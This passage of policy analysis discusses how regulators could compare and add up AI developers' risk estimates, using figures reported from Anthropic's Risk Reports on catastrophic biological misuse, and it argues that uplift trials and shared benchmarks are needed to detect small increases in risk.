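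Regulators may already have some of the information they need. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports appear to contain broadly the same kind of information that California and the EU expect developers to provide. But a regulator can't add one company's "low" risk to another's "moderate" risk. It would have to specify the same harm and period for every company, ask for numerical ranges, and then estimate how far the companies' risks overlap.

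The ranges would be wide. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report gives rough figures for a novel biological weapon much worse than COVID-19: a 1% to 10% chance that a given group tries to develop one, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses it. For ten such groups, multiplying these figures gives a 0.005% to 2% chance of use per decade, or at most about 0.2% a year. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low.

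If the inputs were right, a regulator could be confident that this one risk was below a ceiling of 1.5% a year. It could not detect an increase of 0.1 percentage points by repeating the calculation, because the range for the yearly risk is about 0.2 points wide. It would have to estimate increases by comparing models directly, through uplift trials and shared benchmarks. It would use the rough total only to check the ceiling.
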